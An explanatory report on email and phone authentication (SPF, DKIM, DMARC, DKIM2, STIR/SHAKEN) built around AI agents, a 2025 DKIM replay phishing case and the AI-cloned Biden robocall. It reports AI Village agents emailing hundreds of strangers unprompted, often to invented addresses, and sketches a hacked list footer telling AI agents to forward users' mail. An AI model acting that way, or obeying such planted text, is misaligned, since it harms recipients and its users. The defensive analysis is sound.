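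Guido van Rossum, who created Python, had received a similar email 15 minutes earlier. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, reports "hundreds" of unsolicited emails and a running count of 157 acts by Christmas Day. These figures are approximate because an AI model wrote the account and some acts may not have been emails. The agents checked that Gmail had sent each message, but they received only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

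Van Rossum replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, another programmer, asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people wasn't kind. On 26 December Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. According to AI Village's FAQ, an agent must now submit the recipient and text of any new message to the project's staff, who approve it only if it would be substantially valuable to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who write to them.

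In two weeks that autumn, the project's agents had already sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors, and the agents had invented most of the addresses. Willison argues that the lack of human review was a bigger problem than the errors, because a person should check any email to a stranger before an agent sends it.

### SPF: may this server send for this domain?

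An email has two sender addresses. When one mail server connects to another, it first gives a return address for undeliverable mail, in a command called MAIL FROM. It then sends the message, which includes the From line that the reader sees. Basic email doesn't require the two addresses to match.

The Sender Policy Framework, or SPF, checks the MAIL FROM address. Suppose an agent at opus@village.example writes to a programmer at reader.example. The owner of village.example rents its email service from mailhost.example. Both have published SPF records in the DNS:

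```
village.example         "v=spf1 include:_spf.mailhost.example -all"
_spf.mailhost.example   "v=spf1 ip4:198.51.100.0/24 -all"
```

The programmer's mail server checks the message in three steps:

1. It notes that the connection comes from 198.51.100.27 and that the MAIL FROM address is at village.example.
2. It looks up the SPF record for village.example, which refers it to the mail host's record.
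3. It finds that the range 198.51.100.0/24 covers the address, so SPF passes.

If the connection had come from 203.0.113.7, SPF would have failed. The receiving server would have found no match before reaching "-all", which means that no other server may send for the domain.

*Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) describes several limits of SPF. SPF checks the sending server, so it generally can't distinguish between people who send through the same one, and the mail host has to stop its customers from using each other's addresses. SPF also ignores the From line, so a spammer can pass with their own domain and still show the reader a bank's address. It often fails for legitimate forwarded mail, because the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list of authorized servers.

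### DKIM: which domain signed the message?

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a signature to the message. The sending server hashes the body and puts the hash in a new header. It then hashes that header together with others, such as From and Subject, and signs this second hash with a private key. The most common signature scheme is RSA, which is used in the small example with 3, 11 and 33.

The new header names the signing domain, say village.example, and a selector, say k1, which identifies one of the domain's keys. The receiving server uses these to look up the public key in the DNS at k1._domainkey.village.example. It then recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody has changed a signed header or the body on the way.

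An email's author usually plays no part in authenticating it. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) gives the example of a man called Joe who emails Suzie to ask if dinner is ready. The outgoing mail server signs the message for him, and it would also sign a message from an agent that used Joe's password.

DKIM shows that the signing domain takes "some responsibility" for the message, but that domain needn't match the one in the From line. A spammer can put a bank's address in the From line and sign with a key from spammer.example, and the signature will be valid. Someone can also resend a validly signed email to people the signer never intended to reach. The mail-server developer Stalwart says DKIM2, a proposed successor, is meant to prevent this.

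### DMARC: does either domain match the From line?

DMARC, short for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance, connects the other two checks to the address that the reader sees. The owner of village.example publishes a record at _dmarc.village.example:

```
"v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@village.example"
```

The receiving server compares the domain in the From line with the domain that passed SPF and the domain that passed DKIM. If either matches, the message passes DMARC. If neither does, the "p" setting gives the owner's request: deliver the message as usual (none), treat it as suspicious (quarantine) or refuse it (reject). The server doesn't have to comply. The last setting gives an address for reports about mail sent in the domain's name.

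By default, two domains match if they share a registered domain, so a signature from foo.example.com matches a From address at news.example.com. This is called relaxed alignment. Domain owners can instead choose strict alignment, which requires the two domains to be identical.

To apply the relaxed rule, a server has to identify the registered part of a name. The owner of shop.co.uk controls everything under that name but not co.uk itself. Servers used to consult a public list of endings like co.uk. Under the revised standard of 20 May 2026, they instead check for DMARC records at the full name and then at shorter ones, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The revision also put DMARC on the IETF's standards track for the first time.

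The following table shows how the three checks work together on mail that gives village.example, or something like it, as the sender.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's email arrives directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The programmer's old address forwards it unchanged, with the original MAIL FROM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A mailing list adds a footer and sends it on from the list's own address | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
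| A spammer writes village.example in the From line but uses spammer.example for everything else | Pass, for spammer.example | Pass, for spammer.example | Fail |
| A spammer registers vi11age.example and sets up all three checks | Pass | Pass | Pass |

DMARC fails the mailing list's honest message and passes the dishonest one from vi11age.example. *DMARC* (Herr and Levine, 2026) warns that a message that fails is "not necessarily associated" with the domain in its From line, which doesn't make it a forgery, and that the protocol doesn't address lookalike domains.

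### Reading the headers

Neither Pike nor the project has published the full headers of the Christmas email. These illustrative headers show what the programmer's server might store for the agent's message from village.example:

```
Return-Path: <opus@village.example>
Authentication-Results: mx.reader.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=village.example;
  dkim=pass header.d=village.example header.s=k1;
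  dmarc=pass header.from=village.example
Received: from out7.mailhost.example (198.51.100.27)
  by mx.reader.example; Thu, 25 Dec 2025 18:43:31 +0000
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=village.example; s=k1;
  h=From:To:Subject:Date; bh=[hash of the body]; b=[signature]
From: Claude Opus 4.5 Model <opus@village.example>
To: programmer@reader.example
Subject: Thank you for your work
Date: Thu, 25 Dec 2025 18:43:29 +0000
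```

| Header | Who adds it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Return-Path | The receiving server | The MAIL FROM address, which SPF checked |
| Authentication-Results | The receiving server | The outcome of each check and the domain it applies to |
| Received | The receiving server | The address of the server that delivered the message |
| DKIM-Signature | The sending server | The signing domain (d), the selector (s), the list of signed headers (h), the body's hash (bh) and the signature (b) |
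| From | The sender's software | A display name, which none of the checks shows to be true, and an address, of which DMARC checks only the domain |

A spammer can put a fake Authentication-Results header in a message, so a reader should trust only one that their own mail service added. Gmail shows a summary of its results under "Show original" in a message's menu.

### Why an agent's email passes

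Pike's email probably passed DMARC, although nobody can confirm this without the headers. The agent used an account the project had given it on the project's domain, and Google's servers sent the message. If the project had set up its domain in the usual way, its SPF record listed those servers, and they could add a DKIM signature for the domain.

All three checks worked correctly in passing such a message. Herr and Levine explain that a DMARC pass means only that the domain's owner has authorised the use of the domain. DMARC doesn't validate the part of the address before the @ sign, so the owner of agentvillage.org could have put "claude-opus-4.5", "adam" or "rob.pike" there and the message would still have passed. A pass also doesn't show whether the message is safe or welcome.

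The checks also cannot detect whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Binksmith could have sent the same message from the same Gmail account, and Google's server would have signed it with the same key. A mail provider could look for signs of automation in how someone uses its website, as some shops do, but the recipient's server receives only the finished message.

The display name caused a different misunderstanding. Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such an email, but Anthropic had no part in the experiment. The project chose the name "Claude" in the From line, and DMARC does not cover display names. The domain was much better evidence of who was responsible.

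From that evidence, recipients could tell which project to complain to, and when they did, the project changed its rules. If the agent had used a forged address, Abramov's complaint would have gone to a stranger or bounced.

The project could have taken away the agents' accounts, but Willison points out that the agents could then have registered for free webmail elsewhere. Mail from such an account would also have passed DMARC, for the webmail company's domain, and the recipient would have had more trouble finding out who ran the agent.

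### Three ways for an agent to send mail

An agent can write from its user's own account. If Ana lets an agent into her mailbox at ana@mail.example, everything it sends passes authentication as mail from mail.example, and recipients have no reason to think anyone but Ana wrote it. They will hold her responsible for a rude or mistaken message. The company that runs the agent may not appear anywhere in the headers, just as Amazon saw only the customer when Comet's Assistant was shopping. If the agent sends spam, Ana's mail provider can suspend her account, and she then loses her personal email too.

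An agent can also have an address at its operator's domain, as the AI Village agents do. The recipient can then identify the operator, who can stop the agent. This works well when the operator gives the agent its instructions. If thousands of customers instruct the agents, a DMARC pass doesn't show which customer was behind a message. The operator is then in the same position as OpenAI with its shared browser, and has to keep its own records and act on complaints.

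Finally, some companies rent out mailboxes made for agents. AgentMail, for example, lets developers create inboxes through software, so an agent can get a new address without anyone filling in a signup form. A customer can usually start with an address at the service's domain, where recipients can see which service sent the message but not which customer. The customer can usually connect its own domain instead, and recipients then see that domain and may not notice the service.

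To connect its own domain, the customer has to let the service sign for it. In the general procedure Crocker and colleagues describe for outside companies, the service makes a key pair and gives the customer the public key, which the customer publishes in the DNS under a new selector. If the agents misbehave, the customer can delete that key without affecting its other mail.

Crocker and colleagues also mention that a company may not want an outside provider to be able to sign for every address it has. If shop.example publishes the service's key for its main domain, the service, or anyone who breaks into it, can send mail as director@shop.example and pass DMARC.

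Under relaxed alignment, a signature from agents.shop.example also matches a From line at shop.example, so giving the agents that subdomain and its own key doesn't stop them from sending mail that passes DMARC as shop.example. To prevent this, the shop would have to choose strict alignment for both SPF and DKIM, and then make sure that all its other mail still passed. Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient, so this gap is probably common.

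| | User's own account | Operator's domain | Mailbox service's domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example address | ana@mail.example | opus@village.example | agent42@mailboxes.example |
| What a DMARC pass identifies | Ana's mail provider or employer | The operator | The mailbox service |
| Who appears responsible | Ana | The operator | The service, until it names its customer |
| Who can cut the agent off | Ana or her mail provider | The operator or its mail host | The service |
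| Who else a bad agent can harm | Others who use Ana's domain | The operator's other agents | The service's other customers |

### How senders share a reputation

Mail providers keep a record of how each domain's earlier messages were received. If many recipients marked them as spam, or many of the addresses didn't exist, the domain's next messages are more likely to go to the spam folder. The AI Village agents could have hurt their domain's reputation by writing to addresses they had invented, even though no human read those emails.

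Providers keep reputation records for both internet addresses and domains. Kitterman expects a domain's reputation to be more accurate, because domains usually stay with the same owner for longer. A provider can count a message that passes DMARC towards the domain's reputation. Herr and Levine advise providers not to count one that fails, so a spammer who forges village.example shouldn't damage the real owner's reputation.

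But everyone who sends from a domain shares its reputation. Suppose 100 customers of a mailbox service each have an agent that sends 50 messages a day to Gmail users from mailboxes.example. Ninety-nine of the agents get no complaints, and recipients report 16 messages from the other as spam. That agent's complaint rate is 32%. The domain's is 16 in 5,000, or 0.32%, and Gmail may start to filter mail from all 100 customers.

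The service can limit the damage by giving each customer a subdomain, though a provider may still judge the whole domain. It can also cap how much a new customer sends. Separate selectors alone don't help much, because DKIM is designed to identify the domain that signed a message, and receivers use the selector only to find the key.

### The rules for bulk senders

The 0.32% rate in this example would break a rule. Google and Yahoo introduced requirements for bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025 for consumer services such as Outlook.com and Hotmail.

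| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a bulk sender | A domain that sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | No published number | A domain that sends more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer accounts |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Minimum DMARC policy | None | None | None |
| Spam complaints | Below 0.3%, and ideally below 0.1% | Below 0.3% | No published limit |
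| Unsubscribing | One click, for marketing and subscription mail | One click, for marketing and subscription mail | A working link, as a recommendation |

Google counts mail from a registered domain and its subdomains together, and permanently classifies the domain as a bulk sender the first time it reaches the threshold. A mailbox service could therefore become a bulk sender even if none of its customers sends more than a few dozen messages a day. All three companies may reject mail that doesn't meet their authentication rules.

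These requirements have probably helped DMARC spread. EasyDMARC, which sells tools for managing it, found in 2025 that about 48% of 1.8 million leading domains had a valid DMARC record, up from about 27% in 2023. The share of domains that are protected is lower, because a domain owner can satisfy the bulk-sender rules with the policy "none", which doesn't request that mail servers block forgeries.

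The rules would have made little difference to the Christmas emails. The agents sent hundreds of messages over several days, far short of 5,000 in one day. A personal thank-you note also isn't marketing or subscription mail, so it wouldn't need an unsubscribe link. Van Rossum had to write back to make the emails stop.

Volume limits suit spam in which one sender sends the same advertisement to millions of people. An agent can research each recipient and write each one a different message, as Pike's did. A sender could spread 4,000 such messages a day over 100 domains, and each domain's 40 messages would be far below the threshold. The sender would have to buy and set up the domains, but an agent could do much of that work too.

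### Marking mail that an agent sent

A label could show recipients that an email came from an AI agent, which SPF, DKIM and DMARC can't do. Email already has a header called Auto-Submitted, which the IETF standardised in 2004. Software can set it to "auto-generated" or "auto-replied", mainly to stop two automatic responders from answering each other forever. The header doesn't distinguish an AI agent from a program that sends password resets. An agent that types into Gmail's website, as Pike's correspondent did, also has no obvious way to add it.

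A DKIM signature can also include a more specific identifier, for the "agent or user" on whose behalf the domain is signing. Crocker and colleagues wrote this in 2011 without AI in mind, but an operator could use the field to give each of its agents a stable name. However, DKIM leaves the meaning of the name to the domain's owner, so a receiving server couldn't determine whether "opus" was a machine or a person.

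Email appears to have no standard for labelling messages from AI agents, and the main changes in the 2026 revision of DMARC don't include one. The IETF's work on Web Bot Auth covers only web requests. For now, each operator decides whether and how to label its messages. AI Village used the display name and the notice at the end of the message. With DKIM, the receiving server can detect changes made to either in transit, if the sending server signs the From line and the whole body.

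A standard label would let people filter agents' mail or send it to a separate folder. It would also give operators a reason to omit the label, since a salesperson whose labelled emails go unread will be tempted to send unlabelled ones. Mail providers could penalise domains that send agents' mail without the label, but they would first have to detect it, and a well-written email offers much less evidence of automation than a visitor's pointer movements on a website.

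It is also hard to say which messages should carry the label. The email Pike received is an easy case, because the agent chose the recipient, wrote the text and sent it. But if Ana asks an agent to draft a complaint about her kettle, corrects two sentences and clicks "Send" herself, most people would probably say the email is hers. AI Village's current procedure falls in between, because an agent writes each message and a person decides whether to send it.

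## The replayed Google security alert of 2025: when a valid email signature misleads

In April 2025 a software developer named Nick Johnson received a phishing email that looked like a Google security alert. It said that a subpoena required Google to copy the contents of his account, and it included a link. The email had a genuine Google DKIM signature and passed DMARC.

The link led to sites.google.com, where anyone with a Google account can publish a page. The page imitated Google's support site, and its address was one of the few giveaways, according to The Washington Times (2025). The consumer group Which? reports that the email also got past Google's scam filters. EasyDMARC's *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack* (2025) begins with a phone call from a shaken friend who, like Johnson, had received a fake subpoena email.

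### Why the signature was valid

EasyDMARC believes the attackers took a real email from no-reply@accounts.google.com and sent it on through Outlook.com, according to Briefly's *Google's email spoofed by cunning phisherfolk*. A DKIM signature normally covers the whole body, so the attackers must have got their subpoena story into an automatic notice before Google signed it.

The signature remained valid because DKIM doesn't bind a message to its recipient. DKIM can sign the To line, which is part of the message, but mail servers deliver to the address given in a separate command, RCPT TO, which DKIM doesn't cover. The two addresses often differ for good reasons, such as blind copies and mailing lists, so a server can't reject a message just because its To line names somebody else.

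Outlook's servers aren't on Google's SPF list, but the matching DKIM signature was enough for DMARC.

Engineers call this a DKIM replay attack. Web Bot Auth makes replay harder by covering the website's domain and an expiry time with the signature. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) point out in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* that replay also gets around limits on how much email a customer can send. A mail provider might let a new customer send 100 messages a day. If somebody else resends one of them to a million people, the provider has signed only one message, but its reputation may suffer from all the complaints.

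Johnson said Google first closed his report, saying the system was working as intended, then reconsidered and agreed to fix the problem. Google said publicly that it was rolling out protections against this kind of abuse. It also recommended two-factor authentication and passkeys, a form of login that doesn't work on an imitation site. Google could stop strangers from putting text in its alerts, but it couldn't change how DKIM works for mail from other senders.

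### Honest mail that fails the checks

A lot of legitimate mail arrives by an unexpected route, so receivers can't solve the problem by refusing all mail that does. Suppose Ana, at ana@mail.example, writes to her walking club's mailing list, walkers@club.example. The list's software adds "[walkers]" to the subject and a two-line footer to the body, then sends the message to Ben at ben@reader.example.

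Ana's message now fails DMARC because it comes from the club's server and the changes have broken its DKIM signature. If her provider's policy is "reject", Ben may never see it.

Ana's provider can't fix this by adding forwarding servers to its SPF record, because there are too many of them and they change too often (Adams and Levine, 2026, *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*). Many mailing lists put their own address in the From line instead, which lets the message pass but makes it harder to see who wrote it.

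### Authenticated Received Chain

Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which the IETF published as an experiment in 2019, was an attempt to get messages like Ana's delivered. Under ARC, the club's server checks Ana's message when it arrives and records the results in a new header. It then signs both the altered message and the record. The message still fails DMARC at Ben's server, but the record shows that it passed when it reached the club, so Ben's server may deliver it anyway.

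Ben's server still has to decide whether to trust the club's record, because a spammer can write and validly sign a false record saying that a message from Ana's bank passed every check. ARC needed a way to judge the reputation of thousands of forwarding servers, but nobody built one that worked across the internet. The receivers that used ARC mostly relied on fixed lists of trusted servers, which gave attackers a reason to break into those servers or imitate them. ARC also didn't record what a forwarder had changed, so Ben's server couldn't distinguish a harmless footer from a new link.

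Adams and Levine found that ARC worked best inside a single organisation, where the servers already trusted each other. They want the IETF to reclassify it as "Historic" and discourage new use. According to the DMARC working group's charter, in the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)*, ARC has had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact".

Not everybody agreed at first. In January 2026, Seth Blank (2026) reported evidence of strong adoption and argued that ARC should be retired by its successor. By 1 February, Blank was more comfortable with retiring ARC earlier, according to a message quoted in Brotman's (2026) *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment*. Members were still debating the move on the IETF's mailing list in July and August. In late October the proposal was still a draft, and the group aimed to request approval in November.

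### How DKIM2 follows a message

DKIM2 is the proposed successor to DKIM. Clayton works for Yahoo, Chuang for Google and Gondwana for Fastmail, and their draft of 1 November 2026 would have each server that forwards a message add a numbered signature. Each signature covers the addresses in the MAIL FROM and RCPT TO commands for that stage of the journey. For Ana's message, the chain would look like this:

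| | First signature | Second signature |
|---|---|---|
| Signing domain | mail.example | club.example |
| MAIL FROM | ana@mail.example | walkers-bounces@club.example |
| RCPT TO | walkers@club.example | ben@reader.example |
| Changes to the message | None | Subject and footer |
| Sent to several people by a forwarder? | No | Yes, marked "exploded" |

Ben's server checks that the addresses in the latest signature exactly match those the club's server has just given it. It then checks that the chain of signatures has no gaps. The first signature shows that the message was sent to club.example, so the second must come from there. A server that was never sent the message can't insert itself into the chain, because it doesn't have a key for the right domain. A message also fails if any signature is more than 14 days old.

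DKIM2 uses the same public keys as DKIM, stored in the same place in the DNS. The signing server hashes the body and nearly all the headers, puts the hashes in a header called Message-Instance, and signs that header.

When the club changes the message, it adds a second Message-Instance header with new hashes and a "recipe" for undoing the changes. If Ana wrote eight lines under the subject "Saturday's walk", the recipe would be:

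```
{"h": {"subject": [{"d": ["Saturday's walk"]}]},
 "b": [{"c": [1, 8]}]}
```

The first line restores the subject. The second copies lines 1 to 8 of the body and so drops the footer. Ben's server follows the recipe, hashes the result and compares the hashes with those that Ana's provider signed. If they match, the server can separate what Ana wrote from what the club added. The club can leave Ana's address in the From line, because the first signature still supports it.

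Some servers, such as security filters that remove dangerous attachments, can't supply a recipe for restoring the original body. They can mark it as unrecoverable, but the message then no longer counts as fully verified, and the next server needs another reason to accept it.

DKIM2 also changes how bounces work. Today, a server that accepts a message and then can't deliver it may send the failure notice to a forged return address, whose owner had nothing to do with the message. Under DKIM2, the return address has to match the domain that signed, so the notice goes to a server that handled the message. If Ben's mailbox is full, his server notifies the club. The club can deal with the failure itself, or it can undo its own changes, remove any sign of where it sent the message, and pass the notice back to Ana's provider. In that case Ana would learn that delivery had failed, but not Ben's address.

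### Would DKIM2 have caught the fake alert?

Under DKIM2, Google's signature would have included the address to which Google sent the notice. When the attackers sent the same message to Johnson, his mail server would have received a different address in RCPT TO. The check would have failed, so DKIM2 would have caught the attack in the form it took in 2025.

However, the attackers could have adapted by having Google send the notice to a domain they controlled, then adding a valid second signature as the forwarder, just as the walking club does. The message would have passed with Google's address still in the From line.

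But the second signature would have exposed the attackers' domain, and Johnson's mail provider could have asked why a Google security alert had come through that domain. A large provider could also count copies. If thousands of customers received the same original through a forwarder that hadn't marked it "exploded", the provider would have good evidence of replay. If the forwarder had marked it, the provider would know who was distributing the copies. Counting wouldn't help if the attackers sent the alert to only a few people. Clayton and colleagues claim only that DKIM2 makes replay much more difficult.

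Replay may also be possible while both versions are in use. If Google signed a message with DKIM and DKIM2, an attacker might delete the DKIM2 headers and replay the rest. Unless the DKIM signature also covered those headers, it would still be valid, and DMARC would pass as it did in 2025. Receivers would need some way to know that Google's mail should always have a DKIM2 signature.

### DKIM2 and DMARC in late 2026

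DKIM2 isn't a standard yet. An IETF (2026) call for the working group to adopt the specification closed on 16 March. In July the work was about seven months behind schedule, according to CaptainDNS's *DKIM2* (2025), a guide that its publisher has since updated. That month, developers showed three separate implementations working together. Stalwart says its mail server was the first to support DKIM2, using the July draft. The specification has changed a good deal since then, and a later version added the rule that a signature must support the From line.

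No major mailbox provider supported DKIM2 in August 2026, according to PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained*. PowerDMARC advises domain owners to keep improving their existing checks, including ARC, but Adams and Levine discourage new ARC deployments. Herr's *DKIM2 Best Practices* (2026), a draft published in September, gives guidance on using DKIM2 alongside the older systems. In late November, the IETF was preparing to sign messages on its own mailing lists, starting with ietf-dkim, according to Touil's *IETF to Test DKIM2 Signing on Its Own Mailing Lists* (2026). That should be a useful test, since mailing lists cause much of the trouble DKIM2 is meant to fix.

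The revised DMARC is further along and is already a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track (IETF, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, 2026). According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, RFC 9989 defines the protocol, and RFCs 9990 and 9991 cover two kinds of report. A domain owner can now set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, so village.example could ask receivers to reject mail from the invented subdomain billing.village.example. The revision also drops several little-used settings. None of these changes prevents replay, because a replayed message still has a matching DKIM signature.

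### Agents that send, forward and act on email

An operator whose agents send email should be careful about what its domain signs. If a shop's support agent quotes each customer's question in its reply, a stranger could send it a fake refund notice as a "question", get the text back in an email signed by the shop, and replay that email to other customers. The shop can reduce this risk by not quoting strangers' text, or by making it obvious which words are the customer's.

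DKIM2 would also help a shop that gives its agents their own subdomain. By default, the subdomain's key could sign for the main domain, as with DMARC's relaxed alignment. Clayton and colleagues call this default unfortunate but necessary to avoid disruption. The shop could turn it off with a "strict" flag in its DNS, and the main domain's key would still work for mail from the subdomains.

When an agent forwards an email, the original sender's signature may no longer be useful. If Ana's agent opens the fake Google alert and clicks "Forward", her mail service creates a new message from Ana. Her accountant's server then checks Ana's domain, and the message passes because Ana's account sent it. The accountant may trust the alert more because it came from her.

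The risk is greatest when an agent acts on what it reads. An agent told to follow security instructions from Google whenever DMARC passes would have followed the link in the 2025 alert and might have entered Ana's password on the imitation support page. It would be better for the agent to treat the email as unconfirmed. It could go to Ana's Google account at an address it already knows, look for the alert there, and ask her before entering a password or sending anyone her data.

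The agent would need the same caution with DKIM2. Clayton and colleagues write that a pass doesn't show whether a message is valuable or whether the recorded changes are harmless. If someone hacked the walking club's server, they could add a footer telling AI agents to forward their users' mail to a stranger. The server would record the new footer in a recipe and sign it, so Ana's message would still pass every check.

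## The fake Biden robocall: how STIR/SHAKEN signs a phone call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state got a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to stay at home on Tuesday and save their votes for November. The voice was an AI clone, and the caller ID falsely showed a number connected with Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

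US phone companies sign calling numbers under STIR/SHAKEN to make them harder to fake. Lingo Telecom put the fake Biden robocalls on the network, signed them and gave them the highest grade. The robocalls only played a recording, but an AI agent's calls go through the same system.

### How investigators traced the calls

New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls had gone out. The caller ID did not help investigators find who had made them, so they had to trace the calls back from the phones that received them.

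The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, coordinates these searches. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that the group first asks the recipient's phone company which company handed it the call. The group then asks that company the same question, and continues until it finds the company whose customer placed the call or reaches a dead end. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, requires them to cooperate within 24 hours.

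In early February Formella announced that investigators had traced the calls to Lingo and its customer, a Texas company called Life Corporation. Later that month Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that a political consultant named Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording. Kramer then admitted arranging the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents in the primary, but Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the calls.

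The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, which settled for $1 million in August 2024 and agreed to check its customers' information more thoroughly. Robocallers rarely pay their fines, according to the Congressional Research Service, because the FCC can't sue to collect them and has to refer the cases to the Justice Department. The department actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023.

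In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. Kramer had admitted responsibility for the calls, so the verdict doesn't cast doubt on the tracing. He claimed he wanted to warn people about AI, and the defence argued that the voter-suppression law didn't apply because the national Democratic Party hadn't sanctioned the primary.

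### What the grades A, B and C mean

The grade, or attestation level, is the signing company's own statement of how well it knows its direct customer and that customer's right to use the number (FCC, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, 2026).

| Level | Does the company know its customer? | Does it know the customer may use the number? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | A clinic calls from a number that its phone company assigned to it |
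| B (partial) | Yes | No | The clinic displays a number it got from a different phone company |
| C (gateway) | No | No | A US company passes on a call from abroad |

A call with a B attestation is not necessarily fraudulent, because a caller can have a good reason to display another number. For example, a doctor calling a patient from a personal phone may want the office number to appear.

Lingo knew its customer, Life Corporation, but neither Life Corporation nor Kramer had any right to use Sullivan's number, so the calls should have received a B at best. The signature couldn't reveal this mistake, because it shows only which company chose the grade and that nobody has changed it since.

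### A decoded token

A call over an internet protocol (IP) network starts with a message called a SIP INVITE, in which one phone company asks the next to connect the call. The signing company adds a header called Identity, which contains a signed token known as a PASSporT. Here is an illustrative token for a call like those in New Hampshire, with invented numbers and without the signature that follows it:

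```
{"alg":"ES256", "ppt":"shaken", "typ":"passport",
 "x5u":"https://certs.phoneco.example/k7.pem"}

{"attest":"A",
 "dest":{"tn":["16035550178"]},
 "iat":1705878000,
 "orig":{"tn":"16035550143"},
 "origid":"6f1c2a90-3b7e-4d52-9c18-0a4e5d7b2f63"}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alg` | The signature scheme, which, like Ed25519, uses points on a curve |
| `ppt` and `typ` | The kind of token |
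| `x5u` | The address of the signing company's certificate, which contains its public key |
| `attest` | The attestation level |
| `dest` | The number the caller is calling |
| `iat` | When the company made the token, in seconds since the start of 1970: 6 p.m. in New Hampshire on 21 January 2024 |
| `orig` | The number the caller wants to display |
| `origid` | A code that helps the signing company work out where the call came from |

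Anyone who receives the token can read this information, although the FCC describes it as encrypted. The company uses its private key only to sign the token.

The token covers the number called, so a thief can't reuse it to call somebody else. It also covers the time, and receiving companies normally reject a token more than about a minute old. This makes it harder to replay than a DKIM signature on an email.

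No field describes what the caller will say. The Congressional Research Service points out that STIR/SHAKEN can't determine whether a call is part of a scam or whether the caller will use AI after the call connects.

### Who issues the certificates

The receiving company accepts only certificates from approved authorities, so an impostor can't make its own. A phone company gets one in three steps:

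1. It applies to the Policy Administrator, a role currently held by a company called iconectiv, which checks whether it is eligible.
2. If it is, iconectiv gives it a Service Provider Code token, which is separate from the tokens that travel with calls.
3. It presents this token to a certification authority, which issues the certificate. There were 11 approved authorities in April 2026.

An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the rules. Certificates expire, so a phone company has to keep showing that it is eligible. STI-GA (2026) reports adding and removing many authorised companies in 2025 because of FCC enforcement and other orders.

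A certificate identifies the phone company that signed the call, not the caller. Investigators can still use it to trace a signed call to the company that vouched for it.

### What the receiving company checks and the phone displays

When the call reaches the recipient's phone company, that company does the following:

1. It takes the token from the Identity header and fetches the certificate.
2. It checks that an approved authority issued the certificate and that it is still valid.
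3. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.
4. It compares the numbers in the token with those in the call, and checks the time.

If everything matches, the company feeds the grade into the software that decides whether to connect the call, label it "spam likely" or block it. An A makes a call more likely to get through, so Lingo's mistake probably helped the fake Biden message reach voters.

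Many mobile phones also show a tick or the word "verified" beside a call with A-level attestation. The label applies only to the number, but someone who sees it and then hears the president's voice could easily think it applies to the voice too.

Phone companies also block calls from numbers on "do not originate" lists, and since December 2025 the FCC has required them all to do so. These lists contain numbers that should never make calls, such as unassigned numbers and lines a bank uses only to receive calls. They wouldn't normally include a private individual's working number, so they offer little protection against a call like the one in New Hampshire.

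### An AI voice agent's call, from platform to restaurant

Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to phone a restaurant and book a table for two. The agent's operator doesn't run a phone network, so it pays a calling provider, a company that lets software place calls. The call then goes through these stages:

1. The operator sends the calling provider the restaurant's number and the number to display.
2. The calling provider chooses the attestation level and signs the call.
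3. One or more carriers pass the call along with its token.
4. The restaurant's carrier checks the token and rings the phone.
5. The restaurant answers, and the operator's software listens and speaks through the calling provider.

The calling provider's choice in the second step should depend on which number the agent displays:

| Number displayed | What the calling provider knows | Appropriate level |
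|---|---|---|
| One it has assigned to the operator | Who the operator is and that it may use the number | A |
| Ana's own mobile number | Who the operator is, but not whether Ana has agreed | B, unless it confirms that Ana has agreed |

If a foreign provider sends the call into the United States unsigned, the US company that receives it doesn't know who the operator is or whether the operator has a right to the number, so it would give the call a C.

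The provider can give the first call an A without knowing Ana, because its direct customer is the operator. If another user of the same agent keeps booking tables and not turning up, the restaurant can block the number. If the operator uses one number for everybody, that will block Ana too, as with shared cloud browsers. The operator could instead rent a separate number for each user, which would let the restaurant block one user without learning who that person was.

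Sometimes another company is between the caller and the calling provider. A dental clinic might use an AI platform to remind patients of their appointments, and the platform might use a calling provider. The provider knows the platform but may never have heard of the clinic. Similarly, Kramer was two steps away from Lingo.

The platform itself may count as a phone company. In *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the FCC takes the view that its definition of a voice service provider applies whatever technology a company uses and whatever it calls its product. The company needn't serve callers directly. An AI platform that supplies phone service as well as a voice could plausibly fall under this definition. It would then have to register with the FCC and be responsible for knowing its customers. A platform whose customers bring their own phone service has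 a better argument that it only makes software.

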